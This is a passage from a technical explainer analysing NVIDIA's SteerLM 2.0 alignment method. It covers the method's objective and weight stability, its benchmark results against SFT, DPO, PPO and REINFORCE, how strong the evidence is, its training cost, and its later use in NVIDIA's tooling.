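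Suppose the target is split evenly between answering with a short list and answering with a full explanation. For a policy that always writes the list, KL(Q_θ ‖ P) is log 2 (about 0.69), while KL(P ‖ Q_θ) is infinite. RLHF therefore gives only a modest penalty to a policy that produces one good kind of answer, whereas SteerLM 2.0's objective requires some probability for every kind the target includes. One would expect SteerLM 2.0 to preserve more variety and PPO to be stricter about avoiding responses to which the target gives almost no probability.

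The direction of the KL divergence also explains why SteerLM 2.0 can train on stored text. KL(P ‖ Q_θ) is an average over the target's responses, which stay the same throughout training, so one set of weighted samples works for a whole round. PPO's objective averages over the policy's own responses, which change with every update. But PPO can discover better responses as it trains, while SteerLM 2.0 is limited to the ten it already has. Because the weights always add up to one, training makes the least bad response more likely even when all ten are poor.

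### How stable the weights are

The ratio P(y|x)/Q'(y|a,x) in each weight compares the probabilities of whole responses. A response's log-probability is normally the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, as in the sample code of the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*, so small differences accumulate. If the SFT model gives one response a log-probability that is 0.01 higher per token than the SteerLM model does, the difference over 400 tokens, roughly the length of an average HelpSteer2 response, is 4. This multiplies the response's weight by e^4, or about 55. If all ten responses would otherwise have equal weights, this one gets 86% of the total.

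The target includes the prior, so the formula correctly adjusts the policy where it has drifted from the SFT model. But a factor of 55 from slight differences in wording can easily outweigh the ratings. In the earlier example, responses with predicted scores of 3.8 and 3.2 on both helpfulness and correctness differed by a factor of only 27.

Pandey and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging the log-probabilities over tokens, which reduces the factor of 55 to 1.01. Averaging changes the target, however. For responses that are all T tokens long, the policy that matches the averaged weights is proportional to

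    P(y | x) · P(a | x, y)^T

With averaged log-probabilities, the target is the RLHF optimum with β equal to 1/T, where T is the number of tokens in the response. For 400 tokens, β is 0.0025, which is small enough to let the target move far from the original model. Neither the HelpSteer2 paper nor NVIDIA's guide specifies whether SteerLM 2.0 uses sums or averages. The guide refers to each model's log-probability for the response, which taken literally means the sum. The choice matters for reimplementation because sums preserve the target from Bayes' rule but make the weights unstable, while averages make the weights more stable but change the target.

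The sampling settings also depart from the formula, though less harmfully. With a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, the responses come from a narrower version of Q'. If the stored log Q' is the model's ordinary log-probability, the weights are wrong as importance weights. But w_i and b_i have the same denominator, so a policy that matches the target still has w' equal to b' on any set of responses. The main problem is that top-p excludes some responses completely, so training never compares them with the others, and the assumption behind BRAIN's proof no longer holds.

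### One set of ratings

The objective averages over requests as well as prompts, so the policy should learn to follow many combinations of ratings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the June 2024 version that this would "in theory" require sampling various combinations. They used only one because they wanted good responses. It requests 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. HelpSteer had also used 4 for complexity and verbosity, but they found that 2 worked better with HelpSteer2's longer, more complex responses. The NeurIPS version keeps the single combination but omits the remark about theory.

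If every training prompt carried this one request, as the description suggests, the ratings in the input never varied, so the policy could not learn to respond differently to different ratings. The method then reduces to BRAIN with a fixed condition, in which a good response is one that matches the ratings 4, 4, 4, 2, 2. The policy would get better at meeting that request, but it would not be trained to write a terse answer or one for experts. For any other request, it would still depend on what it had learned from attribute-conditioned SFT, whose weak control over attributes SteerLM 2.0 was meant to fix. This limitation comes from the experiment, because NVIDIA's data format stores a separate request with each prompt and would allow a developer to train on many combinations.

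## Results against PPO and DPO in 2024, and the method's use since

Wang and colleagues compared SteerLM 2.0 with SFT, DPO, PPO and the original SteerLM by training the same base model with each method. SteerLM 2.0 scored highest on MT-Bench and slightly below SFT on the other three benchmarks. NVIDIA's later published work on the HelpSteer datasets used other training methods.

### The experiment

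Every model started from the Llama 3 70B base model. SFT on Daring Anteater produced the model from which DPO and PPO began. The team then used the HelpSteer2 data, or the 70B reward model trained on it, in a different way for each method:

- **DPO** used 7,221 pairs from HelpSteer2. The preferred response was the one that human annotators had rated more helpful, and the team discarded ties.
- **Iterative DPO** continued from the DPO model, which wrote ten responses to each of 20,000 Daring Anteater prompts. The reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a new pair.
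- **PPO** had the policy write responses to HelpSteer2 prompts, which the reward model scored.
- **Original SteerLM** was the model Q' from the previous section, and **SteerLM 2.0** continued from it for two rounds of training on sampled responses.

MT-Bench uses the same 80 two-turn questions as in the 2023 tests, but GPT-4 Turbo now scores the answers. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and its multiple-choice version measures how much probability a model assigns to the true answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 mostly simple requests and estimates how often a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for length. Arena Hard does the same against an older GPT-4 on 500 difficult requests, more than half of them about coding.

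| Model | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.96 | 60.3% | 32.87 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 8.04 | 63.2% | 30.70 | 41.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 63.3% | 29.17 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 56.3% | 33.17 | 39.9 |
| Original SteerLM | 8.17 | 59.2% | 31.10 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, round one | 8.24 | 59.1% | 31.10 | 38.8 |
| SteerLM 2.0, round two | 8.28 | 59.1% | 29.93 | 39.1 |
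| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 8.16 | 61.8% | 34.40 | 41.1 |

Llama 3 70B Instruct is Meta's own fine-tuned version of the base model. Its scores on the benchmarks come partly from public leaderboards.

The MT-Bench scores are not comparable with those from 2023 because Wang and colleagues changed the judge. They replaced the older GPT-4 after finding that 13 of its 30 reference answers for math, coding and reasoning were wrong. The new judge is stricter and gave the 2023 HelpSteer model 6.57, down from 7.54.

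### Where SteerLM 2.0 gained and lost

On MT-Bench, SteerLM 2.0 improved on the original SteerLM by 0.07 points after one round and 0.11 after two. Its final score of 8.28 is the best in the table. The round-two model averaged 1,472 characters per response and the SFT model 1,514, so longer answers do not explain the result.

Before SteerLM 2.0 training began, adding ratings to the input, as in original SteerLM, had already raised the score by 0.21 over SFT, about two thirds of the total gain of 0.32. The choice of SFT data mattered more than either the ratings or SteerLM 2.0 training. With Open Assistant instead of Daring Anteater, SFT scored only 6.75 and original SteerLM scored 7.44.

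On AlpacaEval, however, SteerLM 2.0 scored lower than SFT, at 29.93 against 32.87. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4, so the drop is about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference if the errors are independent, and it could be noise. The 4.5-point gap to Llama 3 70B Instruct is less likely to be noise.

SteerLM 2.0 scored half a point below SFT on Arena Hard, a difference well within the 95% confidence intervals, which extend more than two points either way. On TruthfulQA, it scored about one point below SFT, while DPO gained three points and PPO lost four. Wang and colleagues attribute DPO's gain to its training pairs, because the more helpful response in HelpSteer2 is usually also the more correct one. They suspect that PPO's score fell because HelpSteer2 contains few multiple-choice questions.

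### The explanation from comparing ten responses

Wang and colleagues argue that SteerLM 2.0 suits MT-Bench because many of its questions contain several requirements. One requires the opening paragraph of a story about a time traveler, followed by a three-bullet summary that uses only nouns and adjectives. Ten responses to such a prompt will be broadly similar but contain different mistakes. The policy can learn which small differences matter by comparing all ten, whereas a DPO pair provides only one comparison.

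This is plausible, and comparing many responses also helped in the BRAIN experiments. But Wang and colleagues ran no ablation to test it. They could have trained with two responses per prompt instead of ten, or checked whether the gains were largest on questions with the most requirements.

Two results in Wang and colleagues' own table are reasons for doubt. First, the original SteerLM already beat DPO and PPO on MT-Bench, even though its training never compares responses to the same prompt. Second, SteerLM 2.0 gained nothing on Arena Hard, which also selects for complex, specific requests. They stress that Arena Hard depends heavily on coding knowledge, which could hide a better understanding of instructions.

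Iterative DPO is the closest comparison to a single round of SteerLM 2.0, because both used the same number of prompts and responses, the same sampling settings and the same reward model. SteerLM 2.0 raised its starting model's MT-Bench score by 0.07, compared with 0.05 for iterative DPO, a difference of about three points in total over the benchmark's 160 answers. SteerLM 2.0 finished ahead mainly because it started from a better model and had a second round.

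### How strong the evidence is

The MT-Bench scores have no error bars. The full gain of 0.11 over original SteerLM is equivalent to scoring one point higher on about 18 of the 160 answers. Suppose the difference between two models' scores on the same prompt has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which would be unremarkable on a ten-point scale. The standard error of the average difference is then

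    1.5 / √160 ≈ 0.12

which is as large as the gain itself. Scores that rise in both rounds are somewhat more convincing than a single increase, but one training run per method cannot show whether the order of the methods would hold up.

Wang and colleagues also used MT-Bench to choose checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different points in training. Because the scores are noisy, the highest of several tends to be inflated by luck. For PPO, they evaluated a checkpoint every four steps over 64 steps, which gives 16 candidates. The other trained models also benefited from this selection, though not necessarily as much. Meta's released model did not, so SteerLM 2.0's lead of 0.12 over it is probably slightly overstated.

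The comparison also changes more than the training algorithm. PPO used HelpSteer2 prompts, while SteerLM 2.0 used Daring Anteater prompts. PPO and iterative DPO both reduced the reward model's five ratings to one number:

    0.65 · helpfulness + 0.8 · correctness + 0.45 · coherence

This score doesn't include complexity or verbosity, whereas SteerLM 2.0's target included a rating of 2 for each. Any advantage for SteerLM 2.0 could therefore come from its target ratings rather than its training method. Running PPO with log P(a|x,y) as the reward would have separated these explanations, because both methods would then have had the same target ratings.

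### The missing test of attribute matching

None of the four benchmarks measures whether a response has the requested attributes, although producing such responses was the stated reason for developing SteerLM 2.0. One could test this cheaply by requesting each verbosity level from 0 to 4, having people or a separate reward model rate the responses, and comparing how far SteerLM 2.0 and the original SteerLM miss the requested levels. The 2023 HelpSteer experiments did at least vary the requested verbosity and complexity and measure the length and reading level of the responses.

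The average response length in the 2024 experiments doesn't show whether SteerLM 2.0 follows the requested verbosity, because every response was generated with the same requested attribute values. The requested verbosity of 2 is also the average in HelpSteer2, so a model that ignored the ratings could still write responses of about the right length. The SFT model, which was trained without ratings, wrote responses only 3% longer than SteerLM 2.0's.

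Wang and colleagues acknowledge that HelpSteer2 does not contain every combination of ratings equally often, so a model may follow some combinations better than others. Their experiments do not show how large this problem is or whether SteerLM 2.0 reduces it.

### The cost of training

The NeurIPS version adds a table of compute use, measured in hours on a node with eight GPUs and converted to the equivalent for NVIDIA's H100 chip.

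| Training | Node-hours | Marked as excluding SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SteerLM 2.0 | 1,184 | no |
| Iterative DPO | 656 | yes |
| DPO | 128 | yes |
| PPO | 32 | yes |

SteerLM 2.0 thus appears to use 37 times as much compute as PPO. SFT on Daring Anteater took another 128 node-hours, and adding that to PPO reduces the ratio to about 7. The correct adjustment depends on what the SteerLM 2.0 figure includes, which Wang and colleagues do not break down. Each round of sampling and training may have taken 528 node-hours, since 656 is 128 plus 528, and 1,184 is 128 plus twice 528. The remaining 128 would then be the first DPO run in the 656 figure and an SFT run in the 1,184 figure.

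Wang and colleagues say that most of the compute for SteerLM 2.0 and iterative DPO went on unoptimized text generation, which would need much less compute with better software. Their PPO run already used such software, TensorRT-LLM. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of nemo-aligner*, a copy of NVIDIA's release notes, TensorRT-LLM made the RLHF pipeline 6.96 times faster. If the entire SteerLM 2.0 run sped up by that factor, it would still take about 170 node-hours, five times as many as PPO.

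The remaining difference is unsurprising given how many responses each method generated. Two rounds of SteerLM 2.0 required 400,000, while PPO's settings imply 8,192 (64 steps of 128 responses). In 2023, SteerLM had cost about a fifth as much as PPO, partly because it avoided generation during training. Sampling so many responses removed that advantage for SteerLM 2.0, at least in this implementation.

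### NVIDIA's move to REINFORCE

For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA also trained policies with DPO, PPO and REINFORCE, but not with SteerLM 2.0. REINFORCE is a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. PPO trains a second model, the value model, to predict the reward and measures each response against that prediction. Wang and colleagues instead had the policy write four responses to each prompt and compared each reward with the average of the other three:

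    A_i = r_i − (1/3) Σ_{j≠i} r_j

Training makes a response more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. For rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1, the A_i values are +1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33. The rewards include a penalty for moving away from the original model, as in other RLHF methods.

SteerLM 2.0 also compares responses to the same prompt, using coefficients that add up to zero. But REINFORCE, like PPO, generates new responses from the current policy throughout training, and it needs only a score for each response, not the probability of a particular set of ratings.

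| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Best DPO variant | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 |

The model that scored 85.0 had the highest Arena Hard score on October 1, 2024, and NVIDIA released it as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. Its score is not directly comparable with SteerLM 2.0's 39.1 because NVIDIA started from a newer model that Meta had already fine-tuned, which scored 55.7 before NVIDIA trained it further. NVIDIA also used a better reward model, which scored 94.1% on RewardBench, compared with 88.8% for the one used with SteerLM 2.0.

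The comparison within the table is fairer, because PPO and REINFORCE shared a starting model and a reward model. REINFORCE gained 29 points on Arena Hard, while PPO gained three. Wang and colleagues suggest that PPO's value model introduced bias and instability. They also caution that GPT-4 Turbo, the judge for all three benchmarks, may be too weak to assess the best models reliably. REINFORCE's responses were 27% longer than the starting model's, but it still made a large gain on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length.

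These results do not show how SteerLM 2.0 would have done from the same starting point, but they make its reliance on stored responses look less attractive, since no DPO variant beat either method that generated text during training. SteerLM 2.0 could not have used NVIDIA's chosen reward model without changes, because that model outputs a single Bradley-Terry score and no attribute ratings.

In 2025, NVIDIA's researchers used the same form of REINFORCE for the third HelpSteer dataset, again with Bradley-Terry reward models. They chose it because it had outperformed PPO and DPO in the 2024 experiments. They raised the Arena Hard score of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct from 62.4 to 87.0.

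### Software support and later use

NVIDIA made SteerLM 2.0 available to other developers. Release 25.02 of the *NeMo-Aligner* toolkit, from early 2025, still listed it alongside the original SteerLM, DPO, PPO and REINFORCE. NVIDIA also used the toolkit to produce Nemotron-4 340B Instruct, its large chat model from 2024, but because the toolkit includes so many methods, this alone is not evidence that NVIDIA used SteerLM 2.0 for that model.

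NVIDIA stopped actively maintaining NeMo-Aligner on May 15, 2025, and advised users to switch to a new library, NeMo RL. It archived the old code on November 19, 2025, making it read-only.

NeMo RL supports neither version of SteerLM as a named method. In its 2026 documentation, NVIDIA lists SFT, DPO, PPO, reward model training, several forms of distillation, and GRPO and two related methods. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, scores each response against others to the same prompt, much as REINFORCE does here. A developer could still reproduce the original SteerLM in NeMo RL by writing ratings into the SFT data. SteerLM 2.0 would need a new loss function and the three stored probabilities for each response.

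NVIDIA has also moved its newer models to the new library, NeMo RL. In March 2026, it announced that it had used NeMo RL to post-train Nemotron 3 Super, and published a guide to reproducing the full reinforcement learning recipe. SteerLM 2.0 therefore probably wasn't part of that recipe.

A brief literature search found no independent tests of SteerLM 2.0 and no papers from other groups that trained a model with it. A fuller search might find some, and companies may have used the method without publishing. For now, the evidence on its performance comes from its developers.

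Research on steering models through explicit attributes has continued with other methods. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) build the control into pretraining instead of adding it afterwards. A separate encoder gives their 3-billion-parameter model descriptions of the upcoming text, drawn from a vocabulary of 844 features. The model uses these features to generate text, but the text cannot change them. They report that the model resists adversarial prompts that defeat steering through prompts or changes to internal activations.

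Castillo and colleagues argue that models are easy to misdirect when instructions and ordinary text share one input. SteerLM 2.0 has this weakness in principle, because the requested ratings share an input with the user's prompt. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a prompt can override them.
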